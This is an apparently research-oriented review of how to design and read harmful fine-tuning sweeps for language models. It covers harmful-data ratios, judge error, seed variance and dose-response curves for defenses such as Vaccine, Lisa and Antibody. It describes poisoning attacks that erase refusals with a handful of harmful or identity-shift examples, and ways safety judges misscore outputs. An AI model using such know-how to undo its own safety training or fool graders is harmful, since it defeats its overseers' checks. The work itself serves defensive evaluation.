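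The undefended scores also show that researchers need to choose test prompts and attack data together. On BeaverTails prompts, BeaverTails is the most damaging attack data and Toxic-DPO the least, but on AdvBench and HEx-PHI prompts the order is reversed. Testing only on BeaverTails prompts would have suggested that attack data from other sources are weaker. One possible reason for the reversal is that a model learns to answer the kind of question it trained on. Another is leakage, since the BeaverTails attack examples and test prompts both came from the dataset's test split and could share questions unless the researchers removed duplicates.

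The *GradShield* researchers avoided BeaverTails in their attack files. They used three kinds of harmful data, 100 examples at a time:

- question-and-answer pairs from a dataset called LAT-Harmful, which directly train the model to answer harmful requests
- examples from Anthropic's red-teaming dataset, which contains toxic material but is less direct
- "identity-shift" examples, which train the model to take on an obedient persona and contain little or nothing that looks harmful

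Without a defense, the attack success rates were 98%, 16% and 75%. (The last figure comes from five epochs instead of three and a learning rate three times as high, so it doesn't show that identity-shift examples are stronger than the red-teaming ones.)

The ranking of defenses depended on the harmful data. SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into the user's file, reduced the rate to 0% against the red-teaming data but only to 93% against LAT-Harmful. Llama Guard, a classifier that filters out harmful text, reduced it to 7% against LAT-Harmful but only to 53% against identity-shift data, presumably because the identity-shift examples contain little for a filter to catch. A sweep with one kind of harmful data would miss these differences. Weak attack data are especially misleading, because almost any defense looks adequate when the undefended model reaches only 16%.

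### The ratios in published sweeps

The table converts the ratios in several sweeps into numbers of harmful examples.

| Sweep | Ratios | n | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine paper | 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | 1,000 | 0, 10, 50, 100, 200 |
| Lisa paper | 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 5,000 | 0, 250, 500, 1,000, 1,500 |
| Lisa paper, extended range | up to 1 | 5,000 | up to 5,000 |
| Ham and colleagues | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 1,000 | 0, 100, 300, 500 |
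| *Antibody* | 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 | 1,000 | 0, 50, 100, 150, 200, 250 |
| *GradShield* | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 1,000 | 100, 300, 500, 700, 900 |
| *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* | 0.05 to 0.5 | 1,000 (default) | 50 to 500 |
| *Beyond Average Safety* | 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 | per 1,000 | 50, 100, 250, 500 |

Only the Vaccine grid has a point between zero and 50 harmful examples. (*Learning to Stay Safe*, which isn't in the table, also starts at 1%.) The other grids can miss large increases in harmfulness below 50 examples. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, ten were enough to bring Llama 2's harmfulness rate to 50%.

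*GradShield* doesn't show how few harmful examples would have broken the undefended model, because its attack success rate is already 95% at 100 harmful examples. The rate stays between 95% and 99% up to 900 examples, so all five undefended runs fall on the plateau. The high ratios were still useful for testing the defense, because GradShield's filter needed a second round once half the file was harmful.

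In the *Antibody* sweep, the undefended model's harmful score rises from 2.1 to 27.9 across the grid. The first 50 harmful examples add 8.6 points, and each further 50 adds between 3.5 and 4.9. The curve is therefore steepest between the first two points, where the researchers took no measurements.

At 100 harmful examples in a file of 1,000, the undefended score is 95 in *GradShield* and 15.6 in *Antibody*, even though the *GradShield* model saw each harmful example only three times and the *Antibody* model saw each one 20 times. *GradShield* used a learning rate ten times as high, and the two papers also used different starting models, harmful data and judges. With this much variation, nobody can know in advance where the curve will rise for a new combination of model and data, so a grid has to cover a wide range of counts, including very small ones.

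### Why the clean run is not a zero dose

The Alpaca experiment by Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on a clean file can weaken a model's refusals. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) safety-trained Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, then fine-tuned them on three benign tasks: GSM8K, SST2 and writing code. The attack success rate rose for both models, and rose further when the files also contained harmful examples.

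Alssum and colleagues treat the damage from benign data as catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill, here refusing, while it learns a new one. Harmful examples also directly contradict the safety training. On this account, the clean run measures only forgetting, while runs at higher ratios measure the combined effect of forgetting and contradiction.

Other researchers found that fine-tuning on clean data caused very little harm on two of the same tasks, GSM8K and SST2. In the *Antibody* sweep, the undefended model had a harmful score of 2.1% after fine-tuning on pure GSM8K, or about 15 of 699 answers. Ham and colleagues also found little harm from clean GSM8K, as did the Lisa paper with clean SST2.

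The learning rate may explain some of the disagreement. Huang and colleagues write in their survey that they chose 0.00001 partly because fine-tuning at that rate didn't raise the harmful score much. *Antibody* uses the same rate. The choice is defensible, since the model still learned the user's task and a careful provider might choose the same rate. But it means that a low harmful score at p = 0 is partly a result of the training setup. A sweep at a higher learning rate, or on a service that lets customers choose their own, could start from a much higher harmful score at p = 0.

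The choice of benign data also affects the results. With 20% harmful data, the undefended model in *Antibody* scored 23.9 when the rest of the data was GSM8K and 36.3 when it was SST2. The PATCHER researchers found that their defended model was more harmful when they mixed the harmful examples with Alpaca or a set of coding instructions than with GSM8K. They suggest that general instructions look more like harmful requests than math problems do, so training on them interferes more with refusals. According to the literature review in *GradShield*, Guan and colleagues (2025) even broke a model's safety with as few as 100 unusual examples picked from benign datasets. A sweep should therefore draw its benign examples at random, and the clean run should use the same benign dataset, learning rate and number of epochs as the other runs.

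A researcher needs the model's scores both before fine-tuning and at p = 0 to separate the damage caused by benign training from the damage caused by harmful examples. The Lisa paper reports both. At 5% harmful data (250 examples), its undefended model scores 49.1, which is 15.2 points higher than before fine-tuning. Benign training accounts for 0.7 of those points and the harmful examples for the other 14.5.

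*GradShield* reports a score of 4% before fine-tuning and 95% at 10% harmful data, but its sweep has no clean run, so the dialogue summaries could have caused some of the 91-point rise. In another experiment in the paper, with the same summaries and training settings and 100 red-teaming examples, the score reached only 16%. The summaries therefore can't have added more than about 12 points, unless the red-teaming examples made the model safer.

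Each defense also needs its own clean run. In the *Antibody* sweep, accuracy on GSM8K after clean fine-tuning is 12.2% with no defense, 10.0% with Lisa and 16.5% with Booster. Raising the harmful ratio from 0 to 25% lowers the undefended model's accuracy by only 1.7 points. In that sweep, the choice of defense affected accuracy on the user's task more than the amount of harmful data did.

### What an all-harmful run adds

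A run at p = 1 shows how harmful the model can get with these harmful examples and this training schedule. Without it, readers can't tell whether the undefended model in the *Antibody* sweep, at 27.9 and still rising, was close to its limit. If the limit were 35, the grid would cover most of the damage the attack could do, but if it were 90, the grid would miss most of it.

An all-harmful file also tests defenses that rely on benign data being present, such as Antibody. During fine-tuning, Antibody gives an example a low weight if the model finds a refusal more likely than the target answer. Because the weights in each batch add up to one, this shifts learning from harmful examples to benign ones in a mixed batch, but only from some harmful examples to others in an all-harmful batch. With batches of 16 and at most 25% harmful data, an all-harmful batch almost never occurs, so the published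 grid can't show what happens then. Antibody's changes to the safety training might still protect the model, but someone would need to test this.

Accuracy on the user's task means little at p = 1, as its collapse in the Lisa paper showed. It is better to leave that cell empty, or to use a test of general ability, like the ones Yang and colleagues used, to check that the model still works.

### Spacing the doses

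A grid with equal steps in p, such as 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25%, puts most of its points where the count changes by less than half. Increasing the count by a roughly constant factor works better. The grid below multiplies it by 2 or 2.5 at each step up to 500.

| Harmful examples | 0 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio at n = 1,000 | 0 | 1% | 2.5% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
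| Ratio at n = 5,000 | 0 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 100% |
| Harmful exposures in 20 epochs | 0 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20 × n |

With this grid, the curve would rise somewhere in the middle both for a model that breaks after ten examples and for one that breaks after several hundred. Both file sizes use the same counts from 0 to 500, so their curves can be compared directly.

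Each dose needs more than one run, each with a different random seed. The seed should determine both the training order and which harmful examples go into the file, because at a dose of ten, the choice of examples could matter a lot. Within one seed, the larger sets should contain the smaller ones, so that going from 10 to 25 examples keeps the original 10 and adds 15 new ones. Every defense should get the same files.

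Three seeds is a common choice but sometimes too few. In the identity-shift experiment in *GradShield*, the undefended attack success rate had a standard deviation of about 12 points across five seeds, which rose to 25 points when Llama Guard filtered the fine-tuning data. An average of three runs that variable would have a standard error of about 15 points, too large to rank most defenses. PATCHER's scores varied much less, usually by two to six points.

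### What a sweep costs

Comparing four methods, such as the undefended baseline, Vaccine, Lisa and Antibody, at eight harmful-data ratios with three seeds each takes 96 fine-tuning runs. The total compute time can be estimated from the timings *Antibody* reports for Llama-2-7B on one A100 GPU, with 1,000 examples and 20 epochs.

| | Safety training, hours | One fine-tuning run, hours | 24 fine-tuning runs, hours |
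|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1.00 | 0.26 | 6.2 |
| Vaccine | 1.98 | 0.16 | 3.8 |
| Lisa | Same model as undefended | 0.26 | 6.2 |
| Antibody | 5.81 | 0.46 | 11.0 |
| Total | 8.8 | | 27.4 |

The whole sweep takes about 36 GPU-hours if every seed starts from the same safety-trained model. Repeating the safety training for each seed adds about 18 hours and would also show how much that stage varies. Neither figure includes generating and judging the answers. With a test set of 699 questions, 96 runs produce about 67,000 answers to judge.

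Tuning the competing defenses can take more compute than the sweep. The PATCHER researchers tried eight settings for Vaccine and 16 for Booster before choosing one for each. Based on the *Antibody* timings, safety training for 16 versions of Booster would take about 81 hours. Tuning can also bring back the overlap problem. If researchers tune the defenses on the same attack files they later use for the reported results, the defenses are in effect fitted to the attack, so tuning should use a separate set of harmful examples.

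A good first step is a pilot that runs only the undefended model, with one seed, at all eight doses. The pilot takes about three hours, including the safety training, and shows the doses at which the score rises. If the score has already plateaued at 50 examples, the researcher can drop some of the larger doses and add one of five or fewer examples. The full sweep should keep the clean and all-harmful runs.

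Adding a second file size, 5,000 examples, doubles the number of runs to 192 but increases the computing time much more. With the epochs still at 20, each fine-tuning run takes about five times as long, so the second set of 96 runs needs about 137 GPU-hours. The all-harmful run at that size also needs 5,000 distinct harmful examples, but the attack set filtered from BeaverTails in *Antibody* has only 4,986.

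Testing a second source of harmful data takes less compute because the clean runs don't have to be repeated. It requires 84 more runs and about 24 more GPU-hours at n = 1,000. For a defense that trained on harmful examples, this is probably the better extra test to run first, because changing only the source of the attack data cut PATCHER's advantage on AdvBench from 37.8 points to 4.7.

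## Scoring harmfulness at each ratio

The harmful score at each ratio depends on the fine-tuned model, the questions researchers ask it, the judge that grades the answers, and chance. Changing the judge can change the score at every ratio. With 500 questions, the scores of two equally harmful models can differ by six percentage points by chance alone.

### From prompts to a percentage

For the Lisa paper, Huang and colleagues gave each fine-tuned model 1,000 held-out BeaverTails prompts and had a judge label the answers. In one example, the models were asked how to steal the engine from someone's car. The undefended model gave instructions, which the judge labelled as theft, property crime and financial crime. The model trained with Lisa replied that stealing an engine is against the law, and the judge labelled that answer harmless.

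The score also depends on how the model generates its answers. Always choosing the most probable next word gives the same answer every time, while sampling words according to their probabilities adds noise to the score. Generation stops at a length limit, which was 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) in *Beyond Average Safety* and 256 in a comparison of judges in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025). A short limit can cut off an answer before it reaches the harmful part, so every model in a sweep needs the same limit.

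### Three kinds of judge

The BeaverTails moderation model is a classifier that gives each answer a probability for each of several categories of harm. Researchers count an answer as harmful if its highest probability passes a threshold, which is 0.4 in the original BeaverTails evaluation. The classifier is free to run. According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, their group usually uses it in its own papers, including those on Vaccine and Lisa.

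When GPT-4 or another general-purpose language model grades answers from 1 to 5, researchers have to choose the grade at which an answer counts as harmful. That choice can matter more than which model does the grading. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares two cutoffs on the same set of grades. Counting grades of 3 or higher as harmful gave a rate of 4.6%, the same as human labellers found. Counting only 5s, as Qi and colleagues do in their harmfulness rate, gave 1.3%.

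Refusal keyword matching, the method that takes the least compute, counts an answer as harmful if it contains no phrase such as "sorry" or "cannot". Because it only checks for refusals, it also counts nonsense as harmful. In *PandaGuard* (2025), a judge of this type gave higher attack success rates than three language-model judges for every kind of harm, attack and defense.

Keyword matching and the moderation model can give opposite results on a broken model. The moderation model counted the useless one-word answers in the Vaccine paper as harmless, but keyword matching would have counted them all as harmful because the answer "positive" is not a refusal.

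### How a judge's errors change the curve

A judge can miss harmful answers or flag harmless ones. If s is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and f is the share of harmless answers that it flags, then

measured score = f + (s − f) × true score

False alarms raise the harmfulness score most at low ratios, where nearly all the answers are harmless, while missed harmful answers lower it most at high ratios. The measured gap between a defended and an undefended model is the true gap multiplied by s − f, where s is the share of harmful answers the judge flags and f is the share of harmless answers it flags.

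*What Counts as Attack Success?* gives enough detail to estimate both error rates for four judges. The researchers collected 1,040 answers from two Llama models under a jailbreak attack that adds text to the prompt to get around refusals. People labelled 48 of the answers harmful. The last column applies the formula to a model whose true score is 50%.

| | Harmful answers missed, of 48 | Harmless answers flagged, of 992 | Measured score, % | Score if half the answers were harmful, % |
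|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3 | 48 |
| Keyword matching | 7 | 27 | 6.5 | 44 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2 | 28 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6 | 16 |

All four measured scores are within two points of the 4.6% from human labels, but the judges would differ by up to 32 points if the true score were 50%. OpenAI Moderation's measured score is the closest to the human one, but only 13 of the 58 answers it flagged were harmful according to the human labels. Its score is close because its misses and false alarms mostly cancelled out. The estimates for high scores are rough, since they rest on 48 harmful answers, and a fine-tuned model may write different kinds of harmful answers from a jailbroken one.

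The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on every model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared its judge, GPT-4o-mini, with human labels on 200 answers and found 14 disagreements, 13 of which were harmful answers the judge had called safe. The researchers argue that these misses understate their method's advantage, since the competing method produces more harmful answers for the judge to miss. That is correct if the judge misses the same share of harmful answers from both methods, but a defended model may give vaguer or more hedged harmful answers, which are easier to miss.

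Some evidence suggests that judges' errors vary between models. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* compares two common judges, StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier, and finds that the gap between them depends heavily on the model and the attack. The choice of judge could therefore change the ranking of two defenses as well as the difference in their scores.

Claims that a defense reduces harm to zero are especially sensitive to the choice of judge. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini rated 100%, 100% and 98% of a defended model's answers harmless under three attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same instructions, rated 96%, 95% and 93% harmless. The researchers attribute the gap to refusals that still included some information on the topic, which Claude was more likely to count as failures.

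Adding more judges doesn't settle the borderline cases. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), seven judges labelled the same answers and agreed with a kappa of only 0.23, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Kappa rose to 0.81 when the researchers kept only the answers that all the judges called safe or at least five called harmful. They were building a training set, so this filtering was reasonable, but a sweep can't discard the disputed answers because a partly compromised model probably produces many of them.

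To address this, researchers can save every answer, have people label a sample from both the defended and the undefended model at a low and a high ratio, and calculate s and f for each model at each ratio. Publishing the answers also lets other researchers apply a second judge without repeating the training.

### Sampling error and training seeds

Even with a perfect judge, a harmfulness score is based on only a sample of the harmful questions people might ask. For a score q (as a fraction) on N prompts, the standard error is √(q(1 − q)/N), and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of q. The interval for the difference between two independent scores is about 1.4 times as wide. The table gives both intervals for scores near 50%, where they are widest.

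| Test prompts | One score, points | Difference between two scores, points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.9 | ±19.6 |
| 500 | ±4.4 | ±6.2 |
| 700 | ±3.7 | ±5.2 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±4.4 |

With the Vaccine paper's 500 prompts, the interval is ±6.2 points. The defense's 9.8-point advantage at 5% harmful data is well outside it, the 6.2-point advantage with no harmful data is right at the edge, and chance could easily produce the 3.4-point advantage at 20%. All five gaps in the sweep favor Vaccine, which is some further evidence, though they all depend on the same defended model.

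The ±6.2 interval is too wide if both models answered the same prompts, as they normally do. Some questions get a harmful answer from almost any weakened model, and others get a refusal from almost any model. Those questions add the same amount to both scores, so they can't affect the difference. Only the prompts on which the models disagree matter. If b prompts get a harmful answer from the undefended model alone, and c from the defended model alone, then

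difference = (b − c) / N

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

At 10% harmful data, the undefended model in the Vaccine paper gave harmful answers to 276 of 500 prompts and the Vaccine model to 241, a gap of seven points. If the two models' answers were unrelated, they would disagree on about 251 prompts, and the interval for the gap would be ±6.2 points. If they disagreed on only 85, with 60 where only the undefended model's answer was harmful (b) and 25 where only the Vaccine model's was (c), the interval would shrink to ±3.6 points. Readers can't calculate this from a published table because it requires the verdict on each prompt, so researchers should publish those verdicts or at least report b and c.

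Testing on more prompts doesn't reduce the error that comes from the training run itself, because two runs that differ only in their random seed end with different weights. *Beyond Average Safety* trained each model three times and tested every run on the same 700 prompts. The undefended model's score on SST2 at 50% harmful data averaged 54.6, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points between runs, which the choice of prompts can't explain.

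Three runs also give a poor estimate of the spread. For the paper's own method, the standard deviation on SST2 was 0.2 points at 10% harmful data and 3.2 points at 50%, but the method is unlikely to be 16 times as variable at the higher ratio. To allow for this, a 95% interval from three runs uses 4.3 standard errors instead of 1.96. For the undefended model, that gives 54.6 ± 10.4. If a sweep has one run per point, readers can't estimate the variation between runs, and an interval based only on the number of prompts will be too narrow.

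### Why the score needs task accuracy beside it

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a method for teaching a network a new task without erasing an old one. In the Lisa paper, Huang and colleagues use it as a baseline defense. They add a penalty to the training objective that grows as the weights w move away from the safety-trained weights w_align:

loss on the user's file + λ × ‖w − w_align‖²

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. These are their results on SST2 with 5,000 examples, in percent.

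| | p = 0 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score, undefended | 34.6 | 49.1 | 51.6 | 52.5 | 53.6 |
| Harmful score, EWC | 38.3 | 41.7 | 41.8 | 46.4 | 46.5 |
| Fine-tune accuracy, undefended | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.0 | 95.8 | 95.3 |
| Fine-tune accuracy, EWC | 45.2 | 13.9 | 11.6 | 8.7 | 11.8 |

EWC has the second-lowest average harmful score of the seven methods in the comparison, but after fine-tuning on film reviews, its model labels about one in eight correctly. Guessing would get about half right, so the model probably failed to give a valid label most of the time. A table with only the harmful scores would make EWC look like a good defense that limits the damage at every ratio.

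EWC didn't preserve safety particularly well either. In another experiment in the paper, a model trained only on safety data had a harmful score of 33.8 and an accuracy of 3.6%. After fine-tuning on contaminated files, the EWC model's harmful score was 8 to 13 points higher, and it had learned little more of the task.

Huang and colleagues sometimes combine the two numbers by taking the harmonic mean of accuracy and 100 minus the harmful score. At 10% harmful data, this is 19 for EWC, 64 for the undefended model and 73 for Lisa, so it does show the problem. But it also fixes the trade-off between accuracy and safety, which a provider may want to decide for itself, so it is better to report the two numbers separately.

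A defended model's accuracy is informative only if the undefended model has learned the task. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, retested Lisa on three small models, with 200 harmful examples in an SST2 file of 2,000. Lisa lowered the harmful scores from 88.5–90.0 to 77.5–79.5, and they conclude that accuracy was largely unaffected. However, the undefended models reached only 53% on a task with two possible answers, so they had learned almost nothing. Lisa's accuracy of 53 to 55% therefore can't show that it preserves what a model learns from fine-tuning.

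### Average harm and the worst answers

A harmful score counts every answer above the threshold equally, whether the judge gives it a probability just over the threshold or close to 1. *Beyond Average Safety* therefore also reports the 90th percentile of the prompts' harm probabilities, the level that the worst tenth of the answers exceed. The tested model answers each prompt once, and the prompt's harm probability is the highest category probability that the moderation model gives that answer.

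The two measures disagree even before the attack. Further safety training on 5,000 BeaverTails examples lowered the four-billion-parameter Qwen-3.5 model's harmful score from 43.0 to 35.0 (0.430 to 0.350 in the paper's units), but raised the 90th percentile of harm probability from 0.707 to 0.738. The median harm probability fell from 0.365 to 0.296, while the 95th and 99th percentiles also rose, so most answers became safer by the judge's measure but the worst ones became more harmful.

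Whether this safety training seems to have worked would therefore depend on the threshold. Interpolating between the published percentiles gives a harm probability above 0.8 for about 6% of the original model's answers and 8% of the safety-trained model's. At that threshold, the safety training would appear to have made harmful answers slightly more common.

The rise in harm probability among the worst answers may be noise. With 700 prompts, the 95% interval for the original model's 90th percentile is roughly 0.68 to 0.76, which includes 0.738. The eight-point fall in the harmful score is larger than its sampling error of about five points. Harm probability is the judge's confidence that an answer is harmful, so a confident verdict on a mild insult would raise the 90th percentile as much as one on dangerous instructions.

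The paper's defense addresses the same problem during training. It allows the loss to rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of safety examples. This is a chance constraint, a cap on how often something bad may happen. Limiting the average loss on safety examples can still let a few of them get much worse. If 95 of 100 safe answers stay as probable as before and the loss on the other five rises by 2, the average rises by only 0.1, but those five answers become about seven times less probable.

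Training can't use a count because a count changes in jumps, which leaves no slope to follow. The researchers replace it with a ramp, which gives each safety example a penalty of zero if its loss hasn't risen, 1 if the loss has risen by exactly 0.1, and more beyond that. The average penalty is never smaller than the true share of violations, so keeping it below 5% also keeps the true share below 5%. At each step, the algorithm checks whether the ordinary update for the user's task would break this constraint and, if so, makes the smallest correction that satisfies it. This doubles the time per step. The guarantee holds only for exact calculations, but the algorithm estimates the violations from ten safety examples at a time.

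The sweep uses 1,000 examples, 20 epochs, three seeds and three tasks (SST2, GSM8K and the news-classification task AG News). The harmful scores and accuracies are averages for the small Qwen model, in percent.

| | p = 0.05 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SST2** | | | | |
| Harmful score, undefended | 42.5 | 43.7 | 51.6 | 54.6 |
| Harmful score, chance-constrained | 31.1 | 32.5 | 33.9 | 34.0 |
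| 90th percentile, undefended | 0.810 | 0.828 | 0.862 | 0.890 |
| 90th percentile, chance-constrained | 0.715 | 0.719 | 0.727 | 0.726 |
| Accuracy, undefended | 98.5 | 97.7 | 98.3 | 97.3 |
| Accuracy, chance-constrained | 96.2 | 95.7 | 96.0 | 95.7 |
| **GSM8K** | | | | |
| Harmful score, undefended | 47.0 | 51.0 | 60.5 | 63.7 |
| Harmful score, chance-constrained | 38.6 | 38.9 | 40.4 | 36.0 |
| 90th percentile, undefended | 0.877 | 0.889 | 0.938 | 0.945 |
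| 90th percentile, chance-constrained | 0.837 | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.780 |
| Accuracy, undefended | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.0 | 63.3 |
| Accuracy, chance-constrained | 39.5 | 38.2 | 38.0 | 26.7 |

On SST2, the method keeps both measures at or below the safety-trained model's level at every ratio and lowers accuracy by about two points. The results on AG News are similar, with almost no loss of accuracy compared with the undefended model. The method's lead over the other defenses in the sweep is less certain. At 50% harmful data on SST2, it scores 34.0 and SafeLoRA, which repairs the weights after training, scores 36.3, a gap that variation between seeds could explain.

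GSM8K is a harder test, and the method lowers accuracy there by 27 to 37 points. The 90th percentile also rises, from 0.738 before the attack to about 0.84 at the three lower ratios, so the method fails to limit harm in the worst answers, which it was designed to do. The improvement at 50% came with a drop in accuracy and a standard deviation of 11 points between seeds, which suggests that at least one of the three runs hardly learned the task. SafeGrad, a competing defense that changes the training updates, reached 62.3% accuracy at 5% harmful data with a harmful score of 41.5. That is 23 points more accurate than the chance-constrained model and three points more harmful, and many providers would prefer it.

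The results fall short of the guarantee partly because the constraint protects the probability of 5,000 stored answers, while the judge grades new answers to different questions. The gap was clear when the researchers applied their method to a model that had gone through Antibody's safety training. Its harmful score rose from 20.4 to 37.8 after fine-tuning on SST2 at 50% harmful data, even though the constraint was supposed to preserve the starting level. From the same start, Antibody's own fine-tuning method reached only 27.3, but its accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 90.5% for the researchers' method.

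The paper's test of a defense is whether harmfulness stays near the level of the safety-trained model, but that level can itself be high. On the two larger models, the extra safety training raised the harmful score, from 43.4 to 54.6 for the nine-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 55.3 to 78.6 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At 50% harmful data on SST2, the chance-constrained Llama model scored 77.6, which is better than the undefended model's 91.0 and about the same as the safety-trained model, but 22 points worse than the model Meta released. A sweep table therefore needs a row for the original model, as this paper's main table has, as well as one for the safety-trained model.

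## Reading the dose-response curve

Plotting the harmful score against the number of harmful examples gives a dose-response curve, like the ones pharmacologists draw for drugs. In most published sweeps the curve climbs quickly and then levels off. Three numbers describe a curve of that shape:

- The clean point, S, is the harmful score after fine-tuning on benign data only.
- The half-rise dose, h₅₀, is the number of harmful examples at which the score has climbed halfway from the clean point to the plateau.
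- The plateau, P, is the level at which the score stops rising.

### A formula for the curve

The simplest formula with these three parameters is

harmful score = S + (P − S) × h / (h + h₅₀)

With no harmful examples, the fraction is zero and the score is S. The curve completes half of its rise at h₅₀, 80% at four times that dose, and 90% at nine times. If the score at dose h has completed a share r of the rise, then h₅₀ = h × (1 − r) / r.

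Nobody has derived this formula from how training works, and some real curves are steeper. Under the formula, going from 10% to 90% of the rise takes an 81-fold increase in dose. Raising both h and h₅₀ to a power k makes the curve steeper, and with k = 3 the same rise takes about a fourfold increase. But k is a fourth parameter, and a sweep with five doses is too small to estimate four parameters and check the fit.

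### What a defense can change

A defense can lower the clean point, delay the rise or lower the plateau. Suppose an undefended model has a clean point of 20, a plateau of 80 and a half-rise dose of 100 examples, and each defense changes one of these numbers. The formula then gives the scores.

| Harmful examples | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 20 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 79 |
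| Lower clean point (0 instead of 20) | 0 | 7 | 40 | 73 | 79 |
| Delayed rise (h₅₀ of 200 instead of 100) | 20 | 23 | 40 | 70 | 79 |
| Lower plateau (60 instead of 80) | 20 | 24 | 40 | 56 | 60 |

A test with 100 harmful examples, the default in the Vaccine paper, would rank the three defenses as equal, but they help a provider in different ways. The lower clean point helps every customer, including those who upload nothing harmful, but does almost nothing against 1,000 harmful examples. The delay protects a customer whose file is slightly contaminated, but an attacker can overcome it with more data. Only the lower plateau limits what an attacker gets from a very large harmful file.

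Pharmacologists separate a drug's potency (how small a dose works) from its efficacy (how large the effect can get). *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) applies this distinction to activation steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its internal activations. The paper argues that a single ratio of effects can't identify both potency and efficacy. In a harmful-data sweep, a curve that rises later shows lower potency, and one that levels off lower shows lower efficacy. A score at one harmful ratio can't distinguish these changes.

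### The undefended model in the Lisa paper

Two tables in the Lisa paper together cover the whole range of ratios for the undefended model, with 5,000 examples in every file.

| p | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 0 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 | 3,500 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| Harmful score | 34.6 | 49.1 | 51.6 | 52.5 | 53.6 | 52.2 | 51.7 | 53.2 | 52.6 |

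From p = 0.2 onward, the score stays between 51.7 and 53.6. The average over this range, 52.6, is a reasonable estimate of the plateau and makes the total rise 18.0 points. At p = 0.05, the first nonzero ratio, the score is already 14.5 points above the clean point, or about 80% of the total rise.

The half-rise dose is somewhere below 250 examples, and the grid is too coarse to locate it more precisely. The formula gives 60, but a chance shift of three points in the score at p = 0.05, which is plausible with 1,000 test prompts, could move the estimate as low as about 7 or as high as about 141. Defenses differ most in this missing part of the curve. One that fails at 20 harmful examples and one that fails at 150 could look equally ineffective at 250.

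Results from shorter files in the same paper help locate the half-rise dose. The undefended curve's halfway score is 43.6, and a file with 100 harmful examples among 1,000 gave 44.7, so the half-rise dose is probably just under 100. Vaccine's clean score is 26.6 and its plateau is 52.7, which puts its halfway score at about 39.7. The Vaccine model scored 34.6 with 100 harmful examples and 47.1 with 200, so linear interpolation gives a half-rise dose of about 140.

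In this paper, Vaccine lowers the clean point by eight points, moves the half-rise dose from roughly 90 to roughly 140 examples, and leaves the plateau unchanged. Lisa itself lowers the plateau by about eight points and leaves the clean point unchanged. Both half-rise doses are rough estimates, because Huang and colleagues measured clean points only at n = 5,000 and the shorter files also had fewer weight updates. The clean points probably differ little between file sizes, since both models scored within two points of their clean points before any user fine-tuning.

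A plateau of 53 probably comes from the test questions, the base model's answers and the judge, rather than from the broken model still refusing almost half of all harmful requests. The Lisa paper also includes a model with no safety training, which never learned to refuse, and it levels off at about 55 after the same harmful fine-tuning. GradShield's undefended model, with a different judge and different questions, reaches 95 to 99.

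The height of the plateau may differ even within one paper. In the data-filtering test mentioned earlier, the undefended model's curve was again flat from p = 0.1 to p = 1, but about seven points lower, at 45.4 to 46.3. Taking the clean point from one table and the plateau from the other would give a rise of 11 points instead of 18. All three features should come from the same batch of runs.

### The Vaccine table

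The Vaccine paper tests six methods on Llama2-7B with 1,000 examples. The undefended and Vaccine rows below repeat earlier scores, and the other rows show differently shaped curves. EWC is the weight penalty described above, VLGuard mixes safety examples into the user's file, and KL penalizes changes in the model's output probabilities. The last two columns compare each row's true average with the average printed in the paper's revised version.

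| Harmful score | p = 0 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | Average | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 34.2 | 65.6 | 81.0 | 77.6 | 79.2 | 67.52 | 67.52 |
| Undefended | 48.6 | 49.8 | 52.6 | 55.2 | 60.0 | 53.24 | 53.24 |
| EWC | 50.6 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 50.60 | 50.60 |
| VLGuard | 49.4 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 54.4 | 53.6 | 52.28 | 60.20 |
| KL | 54.4 | 53.6 | 55.2 | 54.0 | 56.6 | 54.76 | 54.76 |
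| Vaccine | 42.4 | 42.2 | 42.8 | 48.2 | 56.6 | 46.44 | 46.44 |

Vaccine's lead over the undefended model is 6.2 points with no harmful data, 9.8 at p = 0.05 and 3.4 at p = 0.2. Of the 9.8-point lead, which the paper's introduction presents as the defense's best result, 6.2 points are already present without harmful data, so only 3.6 points come from protection against harmful examples.

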